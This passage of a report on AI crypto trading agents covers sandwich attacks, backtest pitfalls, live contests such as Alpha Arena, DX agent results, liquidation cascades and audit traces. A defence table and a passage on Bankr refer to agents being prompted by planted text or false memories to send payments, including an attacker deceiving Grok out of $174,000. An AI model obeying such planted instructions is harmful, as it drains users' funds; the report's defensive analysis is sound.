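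People who traded on Solana through bots and trading apps were attacked unusually often. From spring 2025, users of one app, Axiom, were victims at least 13 times as often as their share of trading would predict. That ratio falls by about half when only single-victim attacks are counted, because attacks with several victims can include bystanders caught between the attacker's two trades. Heimbach and colleagues could not tell whether the apps leak orders or their users trade more of the obscure coins that attackers prefer. Axiom had switched on a protective setting for 98.5% of the affected trades since the setting became available, but it covers only one of the routes an order can take.

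A bot that trades on a fixed schedule may be vulnerable even if nobody can see its orders in advance. On the Base blockchain, three wallets sold a similar amount of ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times. An attacker worked out the pattern and placed trades before and after theirs. The attacker earned only about $200, but a bot that placed larger orders just as regularly would lose more. Varying the time and size of orders makes them harder to predict.

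Public dashboards can greatly exaggerate users' losses from sandwich attacks. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines a $1.44 purchase in March 2026 for which one dashboard reported a $1.79 million loss because it misread a trade in an almost worthless coin. Three such errors made up 78% of the user losses the dashboard reported over 30 days. Heimbach and colleagues counted only attacks in which the attacker resold almost exactly what they had bought, which should avoid much of this problem.

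### Which defences stop which attack?

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange key without withdrawal rights | A thief sending money out of the account | Trades that lose money to the thief |
| List of allowed assets | Purchases of obscure coins | Bad trades in allowed assets |
| List of allowed addresses | Payments prompted by planted text or false memories | Bad trades, and theft of the wallet's own key |
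| Slippage cap | Large sandwich losses | Losses smaller than the cap |
| Separate account | Loss of money kept elsewhere | Loss of everything in that account |
| Second data source | Badly wrong prices or balances | Small errors, and false news that both sources repeat |

Several of these defences depend on each other. A slippage cap is useless if the agent calculates the expected price from false data, and a list of allowed addresses offers no protection if the agent can add to it. The user should therefore set these defences as hard limits.

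Providers don't always switch on the strongest protection. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* describes default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, while the list of permitted recipients is off until the user activates it. At $500 a day, the attacker who deceived Grok would have needed almost a year to take $174,000. But these limits work only when the order passes through Bankr's software. A thief who has the wallet's private key, as in the Bloom case, can sign transfers directly, so the user's best protection is to keep most of their money elsewhere.

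## How have AI trading agents performed when measured?

Many studies report impressive returns for AI trading agents in backtests, but results on live prices have been much weaker. In most public contests so far, the typical agent lost money.

### Why backtests mislead

A backtest of a language model may partly test its memory, because the model's training data can cover the period being tested. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, when its training data includes accounts of that month's crash. Researchers can restrict the agent to news from before each trade, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

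*Profit Mirage*, a paper Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that AI trading agents' backtested returns sometimes reached thousands of percent. When the test moved past the end of the model's training data, the best agents lost at least half of their performance.

Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many versions of an agent and reporting the best. Suppose a team combines four prompts with three memory settings, and none of the 12 versions has any skill. If their yearly returns vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best version will gain about 16% on average. Running that version five more times on the same prices wouldn't expose the mistake, because it did well by suiting those particular prices.

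Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers for problems of this kind. The developers of one system, FinMem, chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test. FinCon picked from stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so a stock's eligibility depended partly on news that had not yet appeared when simulated trading began.

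Trading costs can also lower an agent's measured performance. When another team reran a system called TradingAgents on five stocks over a year, its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to variability, was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after.

Xu and colleagues judged each paper on six questions, which made 108 judgments, 88 of them applicable.

| What the paper needed to document | Papers it applied to | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
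|---|---|---|---|---|
| When each piece of information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether the model could have learned about the test period in training | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the final version, and how much repeat runs varied | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Separate results for at least two market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

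The figure in the last row may be too high, since only four papers met that standard according to the review's text. Of ten papers with real market prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

These counts measure what the papers reported, so they don't prove that any particular return was false. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 papers to cover different designs, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. But readers can't rule out that the profits came from memory, selection or missing costs.

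### Alpha Arena

Live tests avoid the memory problem because the prices don't exist yet when the model is trained. The best known is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI lab Nof1. In its first season, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, with the sole goal of maximising profit. All six had the same instructions and price data, received no news, and made a decision every two to three minutes.

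Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, with leverage capped at 20 times. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted. The two accounts agree on the winners but not on the losers.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Return (Sina) |
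|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −62.7% |

The six models together lost just under 30% of their money on either set of figures. Qwen made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on each.

The ranking could have looked very different after the first weekend. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows Claude's account up 23%, at $12,296, a little over two days into the season. Claude held almost $69,000 of bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, and that position was up $1,756. Two weeks later the account was far below its starting value.

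Nof1 warned at the time that early successes might be luck and listed the short period and small samples among the season's flaws. The contest also had no benchmark, such as an account that held bitcoin for the same 17 days.

The next contest, called Season 1.5, started on 20 November 2025 with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Eight models traded contracts that tracked US technology stocks for two weeks. Each model had $10,000 in each of four competitions. One was basic, one set strict limits on losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one allowed high leverage. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall.

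ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 won the tournament with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions. The other seven models had two profitable results out of 28 and lost about 40% on average. Most of Grok's profit came from the competition in which it could see its rivals' results, where it gained 34.6%. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Grok's average gain in the other three competitions was below 5%.

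Alpha Arena's Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina, so the contest has not yet tested any of this year's models. Nof1 plans to let agents search the web and reason for longer. Azhang told Business Standard that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software and data around them to have a chance.

### Comparisons with simply holding the assets

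*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with market indexes, because an agent that gains 5% while the market gains 10% leaves its user with less money than an index fund would. The stock tests ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025 and the crypto test from 1 to 14 November.

| Market | Index return | Best agent | Worst agent | Agents that beat the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
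| US technology-heavy stocks (Nasdaq-100) | 1.87% | 9.56% | −0.06% | 3 of 6 |
| Large Chinese stocks | 1.65% | 1.31% | −3.86% | 0 of 6 |
| Cryptocurrencies | −14.30% | −12.18% | −18.63% | 1 of 6 |

The US result is the most encouraging in any of these tests. But all six agents had larger drawdowns there than the index fund, and the formula for returns included no trading fees. The winner, MiniMax-M2, fell slightly short of the index in both other markets.

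DeepSeek's success in crypto didn't require much skill at choosing coins. It kept up to 41% of its account in cash as prices fell. An investor who put 15% in cash and the rest in the index at the start would have lost about 12.2%, almost exactly what DeepSeek lost.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced another live test, Agent Market Arena. It ran four agent designs, each with five models, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies from 1 August to 30 September 2025. The results for individual assets suggest that the agents did not consistently beat buying and holding, although the paper concludes that they "consistently outperform" it.

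| Asset | Buying and holding | Combinations that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.88% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin Pharmaceutical | −6.89% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.66% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | 18.56% | 5 of 20 |

Most of the successes were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell, where an agent could succeed by not holding the stock or by betting against it. All five successes on ether came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which gained 39.66% with every model, so they amount to a single success. The same design lost 29.15% on Tesla.

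Agent Market Arena used no real money and left out transaction costs, according to AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*. Of the three tests, only Alpha Arena included real fees, but it was also the only one without a benchmark, so none of them can show that an agent beat a simple alternative after costs.

Other contests have produced similar results. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. A company can therefore advertise a profitable model from almost any contest, even if most of the models lost money.

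Professional investors also struggle to beat the market. *Beating the market is hard, even for AI* (Tang, 2025) cites data showing that about 86% of actively managed US large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 index over ten years. An AI agent's failure to beat an index is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than a human manager, though it is a good reason to consider investing in the index instead.

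AI may also be more capable than the public record shows. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Models have also done well on narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Firms with profitable agents may also be keeping them private. None of this helps an ordinary user choosing between publicly available agents.

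### Six months of records from DX

The largest record comes from the DX research group, the lab behind DX Terminal Pro and its successor, DXAP. In DX Terminal Pro, the median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

The 2.3% fee probably explains part of this, since swapping the whole balance 30 times at unchanged prices would cost half of it. Owners still withdrew 92% as much ether as they deposited. Both figures can be right because the median counts every account equally, and people with large deposits may have lost less or left much of their ether unspent.

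DXAP's agents traded at prices from the exchange Hyperliquid, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human retail traders on that exchange over the same days in August 2026.

| Measure | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade, over four days | −0.094% | 0.002% |
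| Accounts ahead over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of new positions that bet on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |

Both groups typically held a position for about two hours, so holding time doesn't explain the agents' weaker results. The agents' preference for betting on rising prices may have hurt them if the market fell that week. The comparison covers only 353 completed trades by agents, and the human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may not represent its ordinary customers.

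The agents have done no better over the longer period, which includes the $217,000 loss described earlier. In a count on 12 July, no user was in profit.

The agents lost money partly because they timed their exits poorly. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but the agents closed almost half of these positions at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This rule would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, or $3.90 on a $1,000 position, but neither it nor any other exit rule the lab tried would have made the agents profitable.

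The evidence has serious limits. The people who built both systems also reported the results, and they mostly publish totals, so outsiders can't check everything, although DX Terminal Pro has a public dashboard. They have a commercial interest in the field, but that makes it less likely that they exaggerated how badly their own agents did. Nearly all the agents used Qwen models, so the results may not apply to other models.

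DXAP's simulator also left out slippage and funding payments, and it let losing positions run about twice as far before liquidation as the real exchange would have, so real accounts would probably have done worse. DX Terminal Pro used real money, but its unusually high fee makes its losses a poor guide to what the same agents would lose elsewhere.

### Do stronger models trade better?

In June 2026 the lab gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models the same 416 situations from its live system. For each decision, the researchers measured how far the result fell short of the best one available.

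The models' average shortfalls ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, a difference of about 11 cents on a $1,000 position, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Running all the situations cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model.

The models differed in consistency. When the researchers required them to trade and repeated each situation three times, Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of situations, and the Qwen models in roughly 90–95%. These changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the choices, which were about as good as random picks.

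The test used situations from only seven days and covered short-term trades with fixed information. Stronger models might still be better at long-term planning or finding their own data. But paying more for a stronger model in a tool like this one won't necessarily make a user more money. Consistency may still help a user who wants to try an agent before trusting it, because a trial reveals little about an agent that would choose differently the next time.

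### Why a few good weeks prove little

An agent with no skill and an even chance of making money each week has a one-in-16 chance of four profitable weeks in a row. Among 150,000 such agents, roughly the number of Robinhood customers with an agent account in September, more than 9,000 would be profitable in all four weeks, and their owners would be the most likely to post screenshots of their results.

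Luck played a large role in the DX results. The lab ran the same strategy on two schedules 15 minutes apart, and one version lost $88 while the other made $21. It also compared groups of agents with identical prompts and found that their results differed by about $3,500. If a developer had changed one sentence of the prompt between those groups, they might easily have attributed the difference to that change.

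A DXAP agent's rank in one period also had almost no relationship to its rank in the next, with a correlation of 0.018 (1 would mean the same order). Picking an agent at random would have worked about as well as copying the current leader.

A large number of trades doesn't necessarily make a performance measurement more reliable. If an agent buys 50 coins on a day when the whole crypto market rises, the 50 profitable trades mostly reflect one correct call about the market. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. They have retracted three of their earlier findings, including two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one.

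A few bad weeks are weak evidence too. The models that lost money in Alpha Arena might have done better in another month.

### Profit and obedience

None of these returns measures whether the agents did what their users asked. In Alpha Arena, the instructions were to maximise profit and the rules allowed leverage of up to 20, so GPT-5 could lose about 60% of its account while following its instructions. In *AI-Trader*'s crypto test, the same model lost 16.41%, which Fan and colleagues blame partly on how rigidly it kept to its target for each coin. Keeping to those targets would have been correct if a user had asked for fixed proportions.

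In an early bitcoin trade in Alpha Arena, Claude kept to its plan and made a profit. When it bought, it set one price for taking a profit and another for accepting a loss. It then reviewed the position 443 times over almost 16 hours and held each time, until the price reached the profit target and the position closed automatically.

At DXAP, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders over 48 hours. A ranking by profit would have counted any of those positions that rose as a success, even though the user's money was at more risk than the agent's plan allowed.

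## What happens to automated trading when prices move violently?

A missing protective order may do no harm in a quiet week, but if prices fall fast, the unprotected position can lose everything within minutes. Even a working protective order may then sell for much less than the user expected.

### From a thin order book to a forced sale

An exchange's order book lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that quote both prices all day and earn the gap between them. They often withdraw their offers when prices swing, because an offer that is a few seconds old can cost them money. With fewer offers left in the book, a seller has to accept lower and lower prices to find enough buyers.

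Suppose a user puts up $1,000 and an agent uses it to buy 50 coins at $100 each through a perpetual future. At this fivefold leverage, a 20% fall to $80 would wipe out the $1,000. The agent also places a stop order, which sells at the best available price once the coin falls to $95. In a calm market, the stop would limit the loss to about $250.

Then bad news arrives and most of the buyers withdraw. The agent's last price reading was $97, so it doesn't act. By the time the stop triggers, the best remaining offers are for 20 coins at $93, 20 at $90 and 10 at $86. The coins sell for $90.40 on average, and the user loses $480. The stop order worked as designed, so the extra loss is a divergence only if someone told the user that $95 was guaranteed. A stop-limit order, which doesn't sell below a chosen price, would have avoided the bad prices but might not have sold at all.

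A position that isn't sold moves towards liquidation as the price falls. Exchanges liquidate before the collateral is gone. If this exchange requires the user's remaining money to be at least 2% of the position's value, it will start selling the 50 coins into the same thin order book when the price reaches about $81.63, with $82 of the original $1,000 left. If it gets $78 per coin on average, the loss is $1,100, which is $100 more than the user put up. The exchange normally covers such gaps from an insurance fund.

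The forced sale also lowers the price for everyone else, which can push the next leveraged account over its limit. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) describes this with a ratio, λ, which is the dollars of further forced selling that each forced dollar sets off. The first dollar leads to λ dollars of sales, those lead to λ² more, and the total is 1/(1 − λ). A ratio of 0.1 turns one forced dollar into $1.11, and 0.9 turns it into $10. At 1 or above, the selling would continue until few leveraged positions were left.

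### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

The largest liquidation cascade on record began on a Friday evening, European time, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Bitcoin dropped from $122,000 to roughly $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, puts reported liquidations at $19 billion and treats this as a lower bound because many exchanges report only one or two liquidations per second. Hyperliquid, whose records are complete, accounted for half of the reported total but only 5% of open positions.

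Buyers disappeared quickly. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimates that the effective number of participants supplying liquidity fell from 8.7 per token at 18:00 UTC to 2.8 at 21:00, when 73% of tokens had fewer than three. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, some observers accused market makers of deserting the market or even coordinating their exit, while others thought the firms were responding normally to risk and had no duty to keep prices stable.

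The chain reaction was weaker than it looked, at least on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma used the exchange's public record of every forced trade to measure the ratio during the crash and found it was about 0.1 to 0.2. Forced sales of $644 million in the first half hour grew to $733 million over the next 15 hours or so, an increase of 14%. The initial shock, the leverage already in the market and the lack of buyers seem to have caused most of the damage. However, the measurement covers only one exchange. A forced sale there can lower prices and trigger liquidations on others, and nobody has yet measured that wider loop.

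Hyperliquid also had a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them through the order book. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, and the backstop took $576 million of them. Garcia Seuma expects stronger chain reactions on exchanges without a backstop.

When liquidations leave a shortfall that the insurance fund can't cover, an exchange can close profitable positions on the other side of the trade, a last resort called auto-deleveraging. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, reports that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by ranking traders on their profit multiplied by their leverage. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took more from the winning traders than it needed to, costing them between $45.0 million and $51.7 million in profits.

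An exchange can ruin a cautious strategy by closing a winning position. Suppose a bot holds $10,000 of bitcoin and an equal bet against bitcoin, so gains on one cancel losses on the other. The price falls 15%, and the exchange closes the winning bet. The user keeps the $1,500 profit but now owns $8,500 of bitcoin with no protection, and another 10% fall would lose $850. The account no longer matches the bot's mandate, even though the bot followed it. A bot that doesn't check its positions after every forced closure could leave the account unprotected for hours.

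Garcia Ocampo and colleagues report that an outage at Binance, the largest exchange, restricted investors from closing positions. Binance said that core trading kept working but that transfers between accounts slowed from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC, according to a summary by cryptonewz (2026). Some users briefly saw balances of zero. An agent that trusted a zero balance could have made the kind of mistake that false holdings caused in the experiments described earlier, even without an attacker.

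Three tokens that traders used as collateral also fell far below their normal value on Binance. One of them, USDe, is meant to be worth $1 but dropped to $0.65. A trader with $1,000 of USDe backing a $5,000 position would then have had only $650 of collateral, so a 13% fall in the position's value, rather than 20%, would have wiped out the account. Binance soon paid about $283 million in compensation.

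Binance says the general crash came before the price errors, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). The times support this, since Binance dates the errors from 21:36, 17 minutes after the worst minute on Hyperliquid. But the slowdown in transfers started a minute before Hyperliquid's worst minute, so it could have stopped some customers from adding collateral when they most needed it.

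Binance also blamed some of the steepest falls on buy orders that customers had placed years earlier and left open. Once the newer buy orders were gone, sales could fill these old ones at very low prices.

### Two earlier failures in the stock market

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The joint SEC-CFTC report traces this flash crash to a fund company's order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

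Trading volume was a poor sign of how many real buyers there were. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program sped up as volume rose, and it finished the whole order in about 20 minutes. The futures price began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

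The selling program ran exactly as instructed. Its owner presumably wasn't willing to sell at just any price, but nobody had set a minimum. Users who set a bot to sell at a fixed pace without a minimum price can make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, placed orders the firm did not want. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, disused function, which the new orders accidentally switched on. This function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

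While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It built up billions of dollars of positions and lost more than $460 million on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers. The firm's systems had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

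Knight's loss happened without a market panic or fake orders from other traders. A hard limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading early, whatever the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of that kind.

### Leverage that ignores volatility

Ordinary users' agents often make themselves vulnerable long before a crash. Barton and colleagues sorted the 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by the contract's volatility over the previous 24 hours, measured as the standard deviation of hourly returns.

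| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median leverage | Median return (basis points) | Liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 5.0 | −10.6 | 0.7% |
| Second | 49.2 | 5.0 | −34.3 | 2.2% |
| Third | 70.3 | 5.0 | −44.5 | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 93.9 | 5.0 | −49.0 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 121.8 | 5.0 | −54.9 | 3.6% |
| Wildest | 175.2 | 5.0 | −98.2 | 4.3% |

The agents used 5x leverage in every group and tended to take larger positions in the more volatile contracts. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. A 20% fall, which would use up the collateral, is therefore about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest group but only a little over twice the typical move in the most volatile. To run the same risk in both groups, an agent would have had to cut its leverage in the most volatile group to about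 0.9x.

Liquidations explain only part of the losses. Even with liquidations excluded, the median return fell from −8.5 basis points in the calmest group to −53.6 in the most volatile. When the researchers applied the same exit rule to all entries, those made in volatile markets were no worse, which suggests that the problem was the size of the positions and the way the agents closed them.

Most liquidations came from agents set to follow recent price trends and trade at the maximum frequency. These agents held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents set to a lower frequency had no liquidations in 411 positions. A provider could easily warn users about this combination of settings before they switch an agent on.

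The developers required agents to state the distance to liquidation, but agents often didn't, and stating it wasn't associated with safer trading either. The exchange, or usually its simulator, liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which agents stated this distance and 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents mostly wrote it down when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Someone reviewing the transcripts would therefore have found the most careful-looking reasoning on some of the most dangerous trades.

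### Fixed stops and targets

Attaching an automatic exit to each trade worked much better than asking the agent to think about risk. The rule described earlier, a 2% stop with a 4% target, added 39 basis points, and about 60% of that gain came from preventing liquidations. Excluding liquidated positions, the rule still added 16.6 basis points because it also stopped agents from holding profitable trades until they became losses.

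Eleven of the 16 exit rules the lab tested did better than the agents' own exits, but even the best rule lost 9.5 basis points per position. Exit rules can limit the loss on a bad trade, but they don't improve the agent's choice of which trades to enter.

Wider stops made results worse by 68.9 basis points in the most volatile quarter of the positions, even though they are less likely to trigger on a meaningless swing. Smaller positions would be a safer way to allow for large swings.

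These results probably make the stops look better than they would be in practice, because the simulator left out slippage. In a real crash, a stop might sell several percent below its trigger price, as in the example of the 50 coins. Liquidations would also happen earlier on a real exchange, which would have made the agents' own exits look worse too.

### Thousands of agents reading the same prices

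Thousands of agents acting together can move a price, even though one user's stop order makes little difference to the market. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a minute. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and volume that the next agent saw.

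The agents also sold together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 times when at least ten agents sold the same coin within ten minutes. In the largest case, agents placed 438 sell orders for a coin called POOPCOIN, typically less than ten seconds apart. The agents' portfolios became more alike during the event. Of the coins held by either of two agents, the average share held by both rose from about 30% to 47%.

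All of the agents used the same model, but 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute windows in which some agents bought a coin and others sold it. The agents made opposite decisions because their settings, instructions and existing holdings differed.

That figure doesn't show that buying and selling were balanced, because a window with 400 buyers and one seller counts as two-sided. The coins traded against pools, where the price depends on that balance. The agents were not identical, but they may not have kept prices steady.

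Barton and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the rushes. The shared model, prompt and data probably all contributed, but human speculators also rush to buy whatever is rising. A fair test would have needed a group of people, or agents with different models, trading the same 12 coins.

Simulations can separate these causes more easily. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts language-model agents into an artificial market. In one of its scenarios, a crash began elsewhere and 400 agents deepened it from 9.2% to 12.9%, even though the market paused trading twice. A set of safeguards that included hard limits brought the fall back to 9.2%.

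The worst crashes happened because many agents sold their whole position within the same decision cycle. When 200 agents each sold in one order, the market crashed in around 90% of runs, but it never crashed when they each split the sale into four orders. Giving each agent its own schedule also helped, with 400 agents crashing the market in 13% of runs. But spreading orders out only raised the number of agents needed to crash the market, and 600 agents on separate schedules still crashed it in 97% of runs. A deeper market could absorb more agents before it crashed.

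The Bank of England has given a similar warning about real markets. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives had drifted. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to find out which design choices cause herding. It is also considering kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

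Breeden added that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so this is a warning about the near future. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank of England expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". Its earlier report on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, notes that AI could also make markets more efficient by improving trading decisions.

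### The crashes of 2026

In early February this year, traders lost $2.56 billion of bitcoin positions to liquidation over a few days, and thin weekend trading made the falls worse, according to Reuters' *Crypto Volatility Triggers $2.5B in Bitcoin Liquidations* (2026). By mid-November, daily bitcoin liquidations had passed $500 million 13 times in a year. An analyst quoted by Haidar (2026), in *Bitcoin's billion-dollar wipeouts becoming an increasingly familiar sight*, said that prices in quiet hours soon reach a point where "an avalanche of stop orders begins".

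The latest crash came on 20–21 November, when bitcoin fell to $55,000. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin's $55K Crash Was Historic* (2026) reports $2.7 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, about 14% of the October 2025 record, including some $650 million within an hour. *When Stocks, Gold, and Bitcoin Crash Together* (2026), from the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust, adds that bitcoin briefly traded at $17,000 on Kraken, where the order book was thin. If so, a stop order set at $56,000 could have sold at less than a third of that price.

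These reports count liquidated positions without separating those opened by bots from those opened by people, so they can't show whether automated accounts sold first or fared better or worse than manual ones.

### Does automation steady users or spread the damage?

Crypto's biggest falls often happen when people are asleep or away. The October 2025 crash peaked at about 5 a.m. on a Saturday in Singapore, and November's low came early on a Saturday. A bot with a preset stop can act at those hours, when a person who is awake may still hold on in the hope of a recovery. In 131 DXAP positions that closed through a preset stop or target, the agents never departed from the plan. Someone who holds a modest position and sets a clear exit in advance has good reason to automate that exit.

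However, bots can watch the market constantly only if every part of the system works. The software error that left 24 DXAP positions without protective orders happened in ordinary conditions, while Binance's problems came under the heaviest traffic. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI service outages, found that liquidations of loans on blockchains fell to about a quarter of their usual rate during these outages. Bots carry out most of these liquidations, so some of the bots may rely on AI. But a liquidation also requires a price to fall far enough, so the drop could also have occurred because the outages happened to come in calmer hours.

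A rule that is sensible for one user can also hurt everyone if they all follow it. A stop order protects its owner by selling into a falling market, and the benefit shrinks as more people set stops at the same price. The DX rushes and the simulations make this danger credible for small coins. In large markets, today's trading agents probably hold too little money to matter much. Robinhood customers had about $250 million in agent accounts in October, while a single day of the 2025 crash wiped out positions worth at least 76 times as much. Rule-based programs have a much larger presence, and the flash crash shows they could worsen a fall long before language models existed.

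To settle the question, researchers would need the orders from every major exchange during a crash, labelled to show whether a person, a rule-based bot or a language model placed each one. They could compare accounts that began the day with similar holdings and leverage. If bots sold more heavily than people in the worst minutes, and did so before prices fell further, that would suggest they amplify market stress. If bots lost less than similar human traders without selling more, that would support the view that they trade with more discipline.

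The public records fall well short of this. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has stopped publishing its files of individual liquidations. Hyperliquid's record links each forced trade to an account but doesn't show what kind of software, if any, was running the account.

For a cleaner test, a provider with thousands of agents could randomly give half of them staggered schedules or lower leverage in volatile markets, then compare how the two groups traded in the next sharp fall. Unplanned AI outages offer another test because they stop many language-model agents at once. If prices reliably fell less during outages than in equally turbulent hours when the agents were running, the agents would probably be contributing to the falls.

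## What must be recorded so that a tool's behaviour can be checked?

Exchanges record the trades made during a crash, but not what kind of software placed each order. Similarly, if a user suspects an agent of ignoring instructions, the account history shows the sale but not the instruction, prices or memory the agent acted on. To check the agent, an auditor needs an instruction-to-settlement trace, which is a record linking the user's mandate to the agent's inputs, its decision and the completed trade.

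### One complete record

In this invented example, an agent manages a $2,000 account with a target of 60% bitcoin. A price rise has taken bitcoin to 66%, so the agent sells some.

| Field | Invented entry | Dispute it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number and time | 1842, on 2 December at 14:05:00 | Which decision led to which order |
| Mandate in force | Version 4: 60% bitcoin, 40% dollars; rebalance if more than 5 points off; no borrowing | What the user had asked for at that moment |
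| Model and prompt version | Model release, prompt template 12, full prompt text | Whether the provider had changed the tool |
| Data shown | Bitcoin at $60,000; account holds 0.022 bitcoin and $680 | Whether the agent had wrong or old data |
| Memory read | "Last rebalanced 20 November" | Whether an old or planted note influenced the agent |
| Decision and stated reason | Sell 0.002 bitcoin, "bitcoin is at 66%, above target" | Whether the agent misread the mandate |
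| Checks | Allowed asset: passed. Under $500: passed. User approval: not required | Whether the hard limits worked |
| Order | Sell 0.002 bitcoin at market price, order 77310 | Whether the software sent what the model chose |
| Fill | 0.002 bitcoin at $59,940 | Whether the user got a fair price |
| Fee | $0.12 | What the trade cost |
| Account afterwards | 0.020 bitcoin and $799.76 | Whether any other money moved |

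The mandate's version number matters because users change their minds. Suppose this user raises the target to 70% on 3 December and a week later complains about the sale. Someone who checks only the current settings will find a breach, even though version 4, in force at the time, called for the sale. For this reason, Barton and colleagues match each DXAP trade to the settings and prompt template in force at that turn.

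The other fields help distinguish between causes that look identical in an account history. If the agent had not sold, the reason might have been that the model misinterpreted the target, the user wrote contradictory instructions, or a safety check correctly rejected the order. The trace therefore needs an entry for every decision, including decisions to do nothing.

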